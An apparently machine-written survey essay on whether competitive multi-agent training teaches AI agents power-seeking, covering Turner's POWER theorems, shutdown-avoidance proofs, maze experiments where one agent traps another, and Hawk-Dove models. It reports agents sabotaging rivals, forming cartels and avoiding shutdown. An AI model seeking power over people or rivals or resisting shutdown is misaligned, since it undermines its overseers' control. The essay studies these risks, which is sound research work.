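# Does competition with other agents make power-seeking the default learned behaviour?

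## The question and the terms it needs

In AI safety, power-seeking means behaviour that increases an agent's ability to achieve whatever goals it has or might come to have. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable AI systems would tend to seek power, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. This argument applies whether or not a system has rivals. Competition may be an additional cause, because a system that trains over long horizons alongside rivals could learn to acquire influence over them as protection, even though its training doesn't directly reward influence.

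In a hypothetical example, two software agents share a grid map. A wall with one narrow gap divides the map in half, and food grows on both sides. Each agent earns a point for every piece of food it eats and nothing for anything else. After long training, one agent has learned to stand in the gap and push the other back. It earns no points for this and loses time it could spend eating. Perhaps it eats more in the end because its rival eats less. Perhaps rivals sometimes raided its side during training, and blocking the gap kept them out. Or it might keep standing there even after the experimenters removed the rival, in which case neither explanation accounts for its current behaviour.

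Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) ran a real experiment close to this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Agents collected apples, which regrew faster near other apples and stopped regrowing in patches that had been stripped bare. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gained or lost points from the hit. Early in training, the agents almost stopped using the beam. Once they became efficient enough to strip the whole map, apples ran short, and they learned that removing a rival left more for themselves. On maps with walled regions that each had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep the others out got most of the apples for a long time. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn had no such advantage.

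### How such agents learn

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number called reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent. The agent doesn't need to want the reward or know that it exists.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Perolat and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.99, at which an apple 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an apple now. At γ = 0.9 it counts for about 0.003%. The choice of γ matters a good deal for the agent in the gap, which misses food now in exchange for a later benefit. If γ is low enough, training won't strengthen this behaviour, even if the eventual benefit is large.

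In multi-agent training, several policies act in the same environment. They usually all learn at once, so the best behaviour for each one changes as the others change. In self-play, a policy trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Multi-agent training need not be competitive. The agents may share one team reward or, at the other extreme, play a constant-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the others lose. The apple game lies in between, since all the players can do badly at once.

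### Power, influence and seeking

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power, for example, and someone who is physically restrained has little power. An action is power-seeking if it leads to states in which the agent has more power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already introduced a measure called POWER, which is roughly the best future reward available from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Power-seeking in this sense doesn't imply greed or malice, and Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term.

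Influence is narrower than power. An agent has influence when its control of a resource, a passage or a supply gives it power over what other agents can do or get. An agent that finds a new food patch on its own side gains power but no influence. The agent in the gap gains influence, but it gains power only if that influence expands what it can achieve itself.

Seeking power for oneself and taking it from others often go together, but an experiment at OpenAI shows that they can occur separately. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, and neither earned any for touching objects. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, which helped them directly. They also learned to lock the ramps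 away. As Carlsmith points out, the ramps had no obvious direct use for the hiders, but seekers could use them to climb over a shelter. Locking the ramps was a form of denial, because it helped the hiders only by limiting what the seekers could do.

An agent can also gain influence without seeking it. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid on intersecting routes, with a large penalty for collision and a small one for every step. Although their starting positions were symmetric, one agent learned to go straight and the other to wait or step aside, a split that resembles the Hawk and Dove game from the study of animal contests. Which agent got the right of way depended on which one happened to reach its goal first during training. The straight-going agent constrains the other in every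 episode, but this doesn't show that it seeks power, because going straight is also the shortest route. Evidence of power-seeking has to come from cases like the gap, where the agent gives something up to hold its position.

Some experiments build something like power into the agents' objective. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) contrasts two such objectives. In earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, agents earned reward for their causal effect on what others did. In the 2026 paper, each agent instead maximises control over its own future states and treats the others as interference. These experiments can show what agents do when they pursue such an objective, but not whether they would come to pursue power without being rewarded for it.

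### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that competition breeds power-seeking may mean any of these:

1. Power is useful when rivals are present: an agent that has more of it does better by its own reward (the usefulness claim).
2. Training against rivals teaches policies to acquire power (the learning claim).
3. The learned habit persists when it brings no reward and no rival threatens (the persistence claim).

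Writers skip the step from usefulness to learning more often than any other. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's own definition moves from "this would help with many goals" to "many agents will pursue it" in a single sentence. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Thorstad adds that agents could well pursue some power without pursuing a catastrophic amount, so even if agents do learn to seek power, how much they would seek remains an open question.

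Training can strengthen a behaviour only if the agent tries it and is rewarded soon enough for training to register it. In the apple game, the agents had the beam from the start but first learned not to use it. A rival's presence isn't enough for an agent to learn a behaviour either. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) distinguish competitive pressure, which an agent can face without ever changing its behaviour, from selection pressure, which shapes behaviour over time. They think it plausible that competitive training could select for traits such as aggression and deception, as evolution arguably did in humans, and they note that little research has examined this kind of selection.

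Persistence is a claim about generalisation, meaning what a policy does in situations unlike those it trained in. The standard example, which involves no rivals, appears in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). An agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the experimenters made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting them long after it had enough. Ngo and colleagues suggest that acquiring resources could become a goal in the same way, since so many tasks reward it along the way. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue more formally that, under certain assumptions about what training leaves undetermined, power-seeking results can be used to predict how an agent will act in a new situation, such as a first opportunity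 to avoid shutdown. Thorstad doesn't find the examples of misplaced goals persuasive, because many depend on very simple systems, and he expects broad training to narrow such errors. That seems a fair objection to extrapolating from the keys example, but it leaves open what broad training with many rivals would do.

Removing the rival while leaving plenty of food on both sides of the gap tests the persistence claim directly. If the agent leaves the gap to eat, it has learned to guard only when a rival is present. If it stays there even though it keeps losing food by doing so, it has the habit that the claim describes.

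### Influence for reward and influence for robustness

Robustness means doing acceptably against many possible opponents, including hostile ones. An agent may hold the gap because doing so raises its intake against the opponents it usually meets. It may also hold the gap when doing so lowers that intake, because it occasionally meets a raider.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, formalise the protective motive. They measure another agent's power over you by how much your expected return would fall if that agent departed from its usual behaviour for one step to do you as much harm as possible. Their smallest example is a one-move game. Playing X earns 3 if the other player behaves normally and 0 if it attacks, while playing Y earns 2 either way. If the other player attacks with probability $p$, X earns $3(1-p)$ on average,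 so Y is better when $p$ exceeds one third.

Li and Dennis then prove that this holds generally. Maximising reward in a game where an adversary seizes control of another player with probability $p$ is equivalent to maximising ordinary reward minus a penalty, weighted by $p$, on the power that others hold over you. So training with occasional hostile opponents can produce caution without a special term for safety.

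This blurs the contrast, because robustness is also reward, averaged over a more hostile set of opponents. The two differ in where the reward comes from. The example also shows that an agent can protect itself without gaining influence. A player who switches to Y escapes the other player's power but gains no control over that player, who can still earn 3. Similarly, an agent at risk of raids could store food or move away from the wall. Robustness leads to influence only if controlling others is the easiest form of protection, or at least the one that training finds first.

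An experimenter could tell the motives apart by training many pairs of agents on the same map and varying only the share of opponents that attack, with enough food on each side that blocking a peaceful neighbour gains nothing. If agents hold the gap more often as attackers become more common, even though this lowers their scores against peaceful opponents, they are holding it for protection. If they hold it only on maps where blocking increases their own harvest, reward is enough to explain the behaviour. Existing tests don't always separate the two motives. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test games for multi-agent learning, includes apple rooms with a single entrance and visitors that never attack. However, the visitors do overharvest, so an agent that shuts them out protects its future apples, which is enough to explain its success without any reference to danger.

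### What "default" has to mean

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says an agent has a default tendency to seek power if most of the final goals it could have would make power-seeking rational. Tarsney also proves that, without substantive knowledge of an agent's goals, its options often can't be ranked by power. The idea of a default tendency is more predictive for agents within reach of near-absolute power.

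For learned behaviour, "default" must also be defined across training settings. Here it means what training produces in most ordinary settings when nobody works to prevent it. One map isn't enough to establish that, because the result in the apple game already depends on the number of doors. A fair sample of settings would also vary how scarce resources are, how heavily agents discount future rewards, how much an attacker loses by attacking, and whether one agent's gain is always another's loss. A result that held only in single-entrance rooms would still be worth knowing, but it would be a finding about defensible resources. Whether AI systems will mostly compete over such resources is a separate question.

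Answering the question also requires a comparison with agents trained without competition. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, even with no rival in the model, so power-seeking in a competitively trained agent may owe nothing to the competition. The baseline is an agent that trains alone with the same reward for the same time. Because it has nobody to influence during training, the two agents should be compared afterwards, by putting both into the same new situation and measuring which gives up more to gain control. A third group, trained with partners who share its reward, would show whether any difference comes from rivalry or just from the presence of other agents.

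### Why the question is live in 2026

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) predicted that labs would stop scripting the roles of cooperating language-model agents and start training them to coordinate. Such training has begun. *AgentJet* (2026), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, is an open-source system that can train teams whose members run on different language models. *s³* (2026) trains swarms of copies of one model on a single team reward, and the trained swarms beat the best of an equal number of agents that were trained alone and work independently.

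These arrangements are cooperative, but agents also meet as strangers with conflicting instructions. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model had orders to convert one program into three different languages, and they began sabotaging one another. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train agents that can cope with opposition from other agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson reports that Anthropic has already trained Claude models to resist adversarial agents, and links that training to illegal cartels and threats against rivals in a simulated business contest. Anderson warns that wider competitive training might bring "attempts to gain power and influence over other agents", and separately argues that groups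 of rogue agents will drift towards ambitious goals. Anderson notes that the public record otherwise shows laboratories training agents mainly as subordinates to other agents, though the incentives to go further are strong.

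## Theorems and computed examples about power among several agents

The usefulness claim is the easiest of the three to treat mathematically, because it concerns what the best possible policy would do and so doesn't require modelling how a policy learns. Most of the work below starts from POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues introduced for a single agent. Extending it to several agents requires an assumption about what the other agents do while one agent pursues its goals, and the results depend heavily on that assumption.

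### POWER on a small map

Turner and colleagues model the environment as a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action, which sets the probabilities of the next state. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the largest discounted total that the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and acts perfectly for $R$. Then

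$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

where $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns a total into a typical reward per step: the weights on future steps, $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the fraction is the inverse of that sum.

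In the running example, an agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can't come back. Each room has two spots. In the right room, the agent can stay on either spot or walk between them. In the left room, it can stay on only one spot and has to step back there after each visit to the other. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

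After shutdown the agent receives the same reward $x$ at every step. Its discounted future reward is $x\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the fraction gives $x$, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room the agent goes to the better spot and stays there. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so either spot in that room has a POWER of 2/3. The left-hand room also has two spots, but the agent can stay at only one of them. If the other has the better reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. The spot where the agent can stay therefore has a POWER of $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

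By the same reasoning, in a larger room with $n$ spots, all one step away and all suitable for staying, POWER is $n/(n+1)$. A second spot therefore adds 0.17, while a tenth adds less than 0.01. On these assumptions, a few options give an agent most of the power that many would, which affects how much power it would seek. This result depends on rewards being capped at 1. If rewards were mostly small but occasionally enormous, each extra spot would be another chance at an enormous one, so the value of adding spots would fall more slowly.

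A rival can be treated as part of the environment in this calculation if it follows a fixed rule. Suppose an agent can reach four spots, two on each side of a wall with a gap in it, and a rival will permanently take the two on the far side unless the agent blocks the gap. If the agent does nothing, it keeps two spots and has a POWER of 2/3. If it can block the rival and still use all four spots, its POWER is 4/5, so blocking the gap counts as power-seeking. But if the barrier also cuts the agent off from the far side, the agent has two spots either way, and blocking the gap doesn't increase its POWER.

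### What the theorem proves, and what it leaves as a conjecture

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. For an agent whose only possible goal was to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about most rewards, which they count by rearranging rewards among states. For example, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the shutdown state and the two spots in the right-hand room in six ways. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, entering the room is best in the four arrangements that put the 3 on one of the spots, and shutting down is best in the other two.

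In the general version, one action offers at least as many options as another if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of the other's. Under some conditions on which states the two actions can lead to, Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. They prove a matching result for POWER, so keeping options open tends to be both optimal and power-seeking. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, they also prove that for any given state, such as shutdown, most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid ending up there permanently.

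One of their illustrations does contain opponents. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost is about to kill the player if it turns left, but turning right leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes within reach. Turning right is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score. The ghosts are part of the environment here, like the walls. The theorem implies that the player will usually avoid them, but it does not show whether the player would gain by trapping them.

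Turner and colleagues also give an example in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. POWER is an average over reward functions, so a state can score highly because a minority of them yield extremely high value from it, even though most yield more value elsewhere.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents in the environment. They add that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. One of their smaller results suggests that a rival could matter most where it can stop an agent from undoing a move. If an agent can step between two states in either direction with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. An agent alone in a maze therefore loses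 very little by taking a wrong step, because it can step back. On a long horizon, a single move can make a large difference only if the agent can't readily undo it, as with shutdown or a door that another agent can close.

Thorstad disputes that the theorem supports fears of AI systems disempowering humanity. Resistance to shutdown would make an agent harder to stop if it were already trying to take control from people, but the theorem doesn't show that it would try. That claim rests on the conjecture, which Thorstad notes is not argued for at length. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent that wants to keep its options open may lose some of them by disempowering humans, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. The same applies to any rival that could also trade, help or open a door, so whether removing it increases an agent's options depends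 on what else the rival would have done.

In another objection, Thorstad modifies the three-way choice by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. Either this prediction is correct, and developers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, but the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

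I think this objection is strongest against predictions about real agents.

It does not invalidate the mathematics, but it shows how much the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. The same problem arises with rivals, because a modeller who treats every position of the rival as a separate state gives an agent many more "options" than one who records only the agent's own position.

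Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearrangements of an agent's values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will choose shutdown, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues don't model the training that would determine which values are likely, and Thorstad expects that an intelligent agent with reasonable training data would be far more likely to acquire some values than others. This is a fair criticism of any step from "most reward functions" to "most trained agents". It doesn't show which values competitive training would favour, and such training might make protective or aggressive values more likely than a random draw would.

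### Adding training to the theorem

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar add part of what Thorstad finds missing. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit what the agent did and belong to the set. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one goal from the set at random. They then place the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it visited in training.

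The proof takes a goal that makes shutdown optimal in the new state and swaps the shutdown state's reward with that of another state, one the agent can reach and revisit indefinitely. Neither state appeared in training, so the altered goal still fits the training behaviour and belongs to the set. If the agent's horizon is long enough, it now does better by carrying on, because it can collect the high reward repeatedly. With $n$ suitable states, each goal that makes shutdown optimal has $n$ counterparts that make carrying on optimal. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine suitable states.

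A state is suitable if the discounted number of visits to it exceeds one. For a state ten steps away where the agent can then remain, this number is $0.9^9/0.1$, or about 3.9, at γ = 0.9, so the state is suitable. At γ = 0.5 the number is only about 0.004, so it isn't. A longer horizon (higher γ) makes states farther away suitable, which raises the guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption of a random draw, and Thorstad's objection to rearrangements applies to that assumption too. Krakovna and Kramar list it among their simplifications, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all and that the new situation is completely separate from training. Their model also has only one agent. With rivals, the training-compatible set would plausibly contain more goals. If an agent always held the gap while raiders were around, "protect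 my food" and "hold the gap" would both fit its behaviour, but only the second would keep it there after the raiders had gone. The persistence claim could hold in this way, but the proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce the second goal.

Both theorems concern what would be optimal, not how an agent learns. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, partly closes this gap by extending the results to a wide range of decision procedures that aren't optimal. It also proves that the share of such a procedure's settings that lead to power-seeking grows as more power becomes available.

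### Constant-sum games

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout, extend the measure to several agents. They define a player's POWER as the best result it could achieve if the other players kept their current strategies, averaged over its possible goals.

Their players move once, at the same time. Before the game, each player $i$ receives a type $t_i$, which fixes its goal, from a distribution that all the players know. A strategy profile σ gives each player a rule for choosing an action, or a random mixture of actions, once it has its type. When the players choose the actions $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, player $i$ receives $r_i(t_i,a)$. Write $f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})$ for the reward that player $i$ can expect from action $a_i$ when the others follow σ. Then

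$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

Now suppose that the players' rewards always add up to a constant $c$. midco and TurnTrout prove that their POWERs then add up to at least $c$, with equality exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof compares what each player could get with what it does get. The best action earns at least as much as the player's actual mixture of actions, because a maximum can't be smaller than an average:

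$$\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\sigma_i(t_i)}\big[f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\big]$$

Averaging over types and adding up the players gives

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i(t_i,a)\Big]=c$$

The two sides are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player's strategy is a best response to the others.

For example, in matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, so $c=0$. Each player has only one possible goal, so its POWER is the most it could win on average against the other's current strategy.

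| Matcher's strategy | Opponent's strategy | Matcher's POWER | Opponent's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always heads | Mixes evenly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixes evenly | Mixes evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the matcher plays predictably, so the opponent could win every time by showing tails. That gives the opponent a POWER of 1, although it mixes evenly and its winnings average zero. The extra POWER comes from this unused opportunity. When both players mix evenly, neither can exploit the other, and the sum of their POWER falls to the constant.

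Power is scarce among good players in the sense that, if they move from one situation to another with the same constant, any POWER that one of them gains must come from the others. Among poor players, several can have the power to win at once. midco and TurnTrout give the example of two chess beginners, either of whom a perfect player could easily beat. They suggest that power will become scarcer as agents become more capable and take their opportunities. On this view, conflict over resources would appear late, among agents skilled enough to leave each other no opportunities to exploit.

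The theorem doesn't show that anyone would seek power, because a player in this model can't raise its own POWER by anything it does within the game. Player $i$'s POWER depends on the other players' strategies but not on its own. As Stavrianos remarks in the discussion below the post, playing better leaves your own POWER unchanged and lowers your opponents'. To represent power-seeking, the model would need a sequence of moves in which an action now leads to a stronger position later, as when an agent gives up food to reach the gap. midco and TurnTrout planned such an extension but didn't include it.

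Some readers doubted that the definition captures power. Adam Shimi at first found the theorem close to obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves less for the others. Turner replied that he had expected the sum to stay constant however people played, and was surprised that it didn't. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that on this definition a group has more total power the worse everyone plays, and suggested measuring each player's share instead. Turner defended the original measure, arguing that bad play does create opportunities for others. Both measures seem reasonable for different purposes, but a fall in total power doesn't mean that the players became worse off, since in matching pennies their combined winnings are zero in every row.

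Turner has since qualified the framework. In a note above a copy of Stavrianos's text on his site, he calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. The mathematics doesn't depend on treating them that way, but applying results about optimal players to trained ones does.

### When one agent's power costs another

Players in a constant-sum game are in conflict by definition, so the theorem can't show that conflict arises among agents whose goals merely differ. Many of these situations, including the apple game, aren't constant-sum. midco and TurnTrout propose more broadly that one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's, but this is a conjecture outside constant-sum games.

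They also suspect that when all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as if it could choose everyone's actions. As worded, this can't hold for every way of playing. Suppose two players each receive 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If both are choosing B, neither can get more than 1 by changing alone, although each would get 2 if it could choose for both. Players with shared goals have no motive for conflict, but poor coordination can still leave them all with less power than they could have.

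Tarsney gives a case in which power isn't scarce. A group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested. Given the others' dispositions, each friend has absolute power over the order. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one agent can secure its preferred outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it. An agent that seeks power under these conditions must to some extent seek to disempower others. Tarsney presents this as plausible rather than proved, and in 2025 still called for formal work on when disempowering others is useful for most goals.

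The pizza case matters for competition because agents can learn to defer. An agent doesn't need to control the gap if its neighbours reliably step aside, so training that produced such neighbours would remove much of the reason to control it, while training that produced stubborn neighbours would strengthen that reason.

Tarsney's theorem about ranking options raises a further difficulty, since the kind of power an agent needs depends on its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 would choose the first option, because ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected value of 1, compared with 5/6 from the second.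 An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 would choose the second option, because promoting its favourite gives it 1/2, compared with 1/3 from the first.

An agent that is doing well and fears a raid resembles the easily pleased agent. It would want the power to prevent one bad outcome, but it might have little use for the power to do anything more ambitious. So if competition does teach agents to seek power for protection, they may seek a narrower kind of power than the kind that worries people most.

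Tarsney adds that in a world of many powerful agents, where near-absolute power is out of reach, trying for more power carries large risks and closes off attractive alternatives. Someone who wants a quiet private life, for instance, may have to give it up to pursue power. This weakens the simple claim that rivals make power-seeking more likely. Rivals can make power more useful as protection, but they can also increase the risks and sacrifices of pursuing it and limit how much of it an agent can get.

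### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, computed what happens when two agents' goals are unrelated. Edouard Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, and simonsdsuo is the forum name of Simon Suo. They call one agent human and the other AI, although both are simple simulated agents. The names reflect the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that, to it, people would seem to stand still.

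Based on that assumption, Harris and simonsdsuo drew a reward function for the human agent and worked out its optimal policy while the AI agent moved at random, as if it were part of the environment. They then froze the human agent's policy, drew an unrelated reward function for the AI agent, and worked out the AI agent's optimal policy in response. Averaging over many such pairs of reward functions gave each agent's POWER in every state. The AI agent's POWER is the value of playing optimally against the human agent, and the human agent's is the value of keeping a policy that stopped being optimal once the AI agent began pursuing its own reward.

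The maze is a 7-by-7 grid with 31 open cells, and each agent can be in any of them, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. Harris and simonsdsuo correlated the two agents' POWER across these states. A negative correlation means that one agent tends to have little power in states where the other has a lot. They did this for a short horizon and a long one, first allowing the agents to occupy the same cell and then forbidding it, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 states.

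| Discount factor | Agents may overlap | Overlap forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 (short horizon) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 (long horizon) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even though the agents' rewards are unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". Adding a second agent isn't enough to produce it, because the agents' POWERs match perfectly when they have the same reward function. Unlike the constant-sum theorem, this result doesn't assume that the agents' goals are opposed.

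At γ = 0.1, nine tenths of the weight on the future falls on the next step, so local choices dominate. The human agent has the most POWER when it is at a junction and the AI agent is at a dead end. In one comparison, with the human agent in the same place, its POWER is 0.680 when the AI agent is in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent is at a junction. The correlation shows that the two agents' interests tend to be opposed, but the difference in POWER here is only about 4%. The AI agent's POWER hardly depends on where the human agent is, apparently because the AI agent can exploit the human agent's fixed policy from almost anywhere.

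Forbidding overlap makes the short-horizon correlation less negative. Agents in neighbouring cells now block each other's next move, so both have less POWER there and share an interest in keeping apart, which offsets some of the conflict. The ban also reverses the comparison above. The human agent's POWER falls to 0.640 in the corridor case, where the agents are side by side, and is 0.651 in the junction case.

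At γ = 0.99 the same rule has the opposite effect. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, where one agent can trap the other by standing in the right place. The human agent's POWER is especially low in two cells of this corridor when the AI agent is two steps away from being able to block the exit. The AI agent's POWER is highest in those same situations. Blocking is of little use on a short horizon because its benefits come later. Harris and simonsdsuo report that signs of the blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised them, but they didn't publish the data for the values in between.

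The blocked corridor is the closest of these results to the agent in the gap. It shows that control over another agent's movements can be worth having when the two have unrelated goals and the horizon is long. The corridor matters because the trapped agent can't walk back out, which fits Turner and colleagues' result about steps that an agent can reverse.

How far this result generalises depends on how rewards are assigned. Harris and simonsdsuo assign a separate random reward to each joint state, so an agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. When the AI agent moves, the human agent faces a completely different set of rewards, even if the two never touch. An agent that can hold another in place therefore controls part of what determines its own reward. In the apple game, by contrast, a rival's position matters only through the apples it eats and the shots it fires. If rewards in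 the maze depended only on an agent's own cell, trapping the other agent would probably be worth less, though it would still keep that agent out of the way.

The correlations also count every joint state equally, however rarely the agents would visit it, so they don't show how the agents behave. The published results don't include how often the AI agent goes to the corridor and blocks it. High POWER in a blocking position shows that the position would help with many goals, but for some of those goals, getting there may set the agent back more than being there would help.

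Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and say they chose the few cases they present from hundreds of experiments. They used only uniformly random rewards, although real-world rewards are often sparse, with a few very large ones. They also note that the AI agent's initial behaviour, while the human agent is learning, affected the results fairly strongly in early tests. In the published mazes that behaviour is always random, so the human agent never learns against an opponent that acts with purpose, and it cannot adapt later, as it could if both agents learned at the same time. If it kept learning, it might avoid the corridor, which would make the AI agent's blocking position much less valuable.

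## Game models of animal contests

In the maze, one agent kept a fixed policy while the other adapted to exploit it. Biologists who study fights within a species can't make that simplification, because natural selection acts on all the animals at once. Since the 1970s they have built game models in which each animal's best behaviour depends on what the rest of the population does. These models are far simpler than the maze, often with one prize and two possible actions, but they show which behaviour lasts when every contestant can adjust. Like training, selection makes successful behaviour more common, but the same results may not hold for agents that learn.

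The models began as an attempt to explain why rival males often fight without seriously injuring each other. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) describes how males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and how mule deer bucks hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The usual explanation was that restraint benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought that selection between groups was rarely strong enough to produce such behaviour, so they asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

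### Evolutionarily stable strategies

A strategy in these models is a rule for what to do in every situation that can arise in a contest. Payoffs measure how a contest changes an animal's expected number of offspring. Write $E(S,T)$ for the average payoff to an animal that plays $S$ against one that plays $T$. Then $S$ is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every alternative $T$, one of two conditions holds:

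1. $E(S,S) > E(T,S)$
2. $E(S,S) = E(T,S)$ and $E(S,T) > E(T,T)$

If a few mutants play $T$ in a population that plays $S$, nearly all their opponents play $S$, so under the first condition the mutants do worse and die out. If $T$ does exactly as well as $S$ against $S$, the second condition requires $S$ to do better than $T$ in the rare meetings with mutants. When everyone plays an evolutionarily stable strategy, the result is always a Nash equilibrium. The second condition excludes some Nash equilibria in which mutants do no worse and so could spread by chance.

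A strategy is stable only against a given set of alternatives, and adding a new one can make it unstable. Some games have several stable strategies and some have none. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), John Haigh constructed a three-strategy game with no stable strategy. In a simulated population playing a game of this kind, the mix of strategies cycled without settling.

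### Hawk and Dove

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analysed a contest with two basic strategies. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. The prize adds $V$ to a contestant's payoff and an injury subtracts $C$. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured. When two Doves meet, each is equally likely to get the prize, and they do not fight.

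| Payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ |
| Dove | $0$ | $V/2$ |

If a share $p$ of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk's average payoff minus a Dove's is

$$\left[p\,\frac{V-C}{2}+(1-p)V\right]-(1-p)\frac{V}{2}=\frac{V-pC}{2}$$

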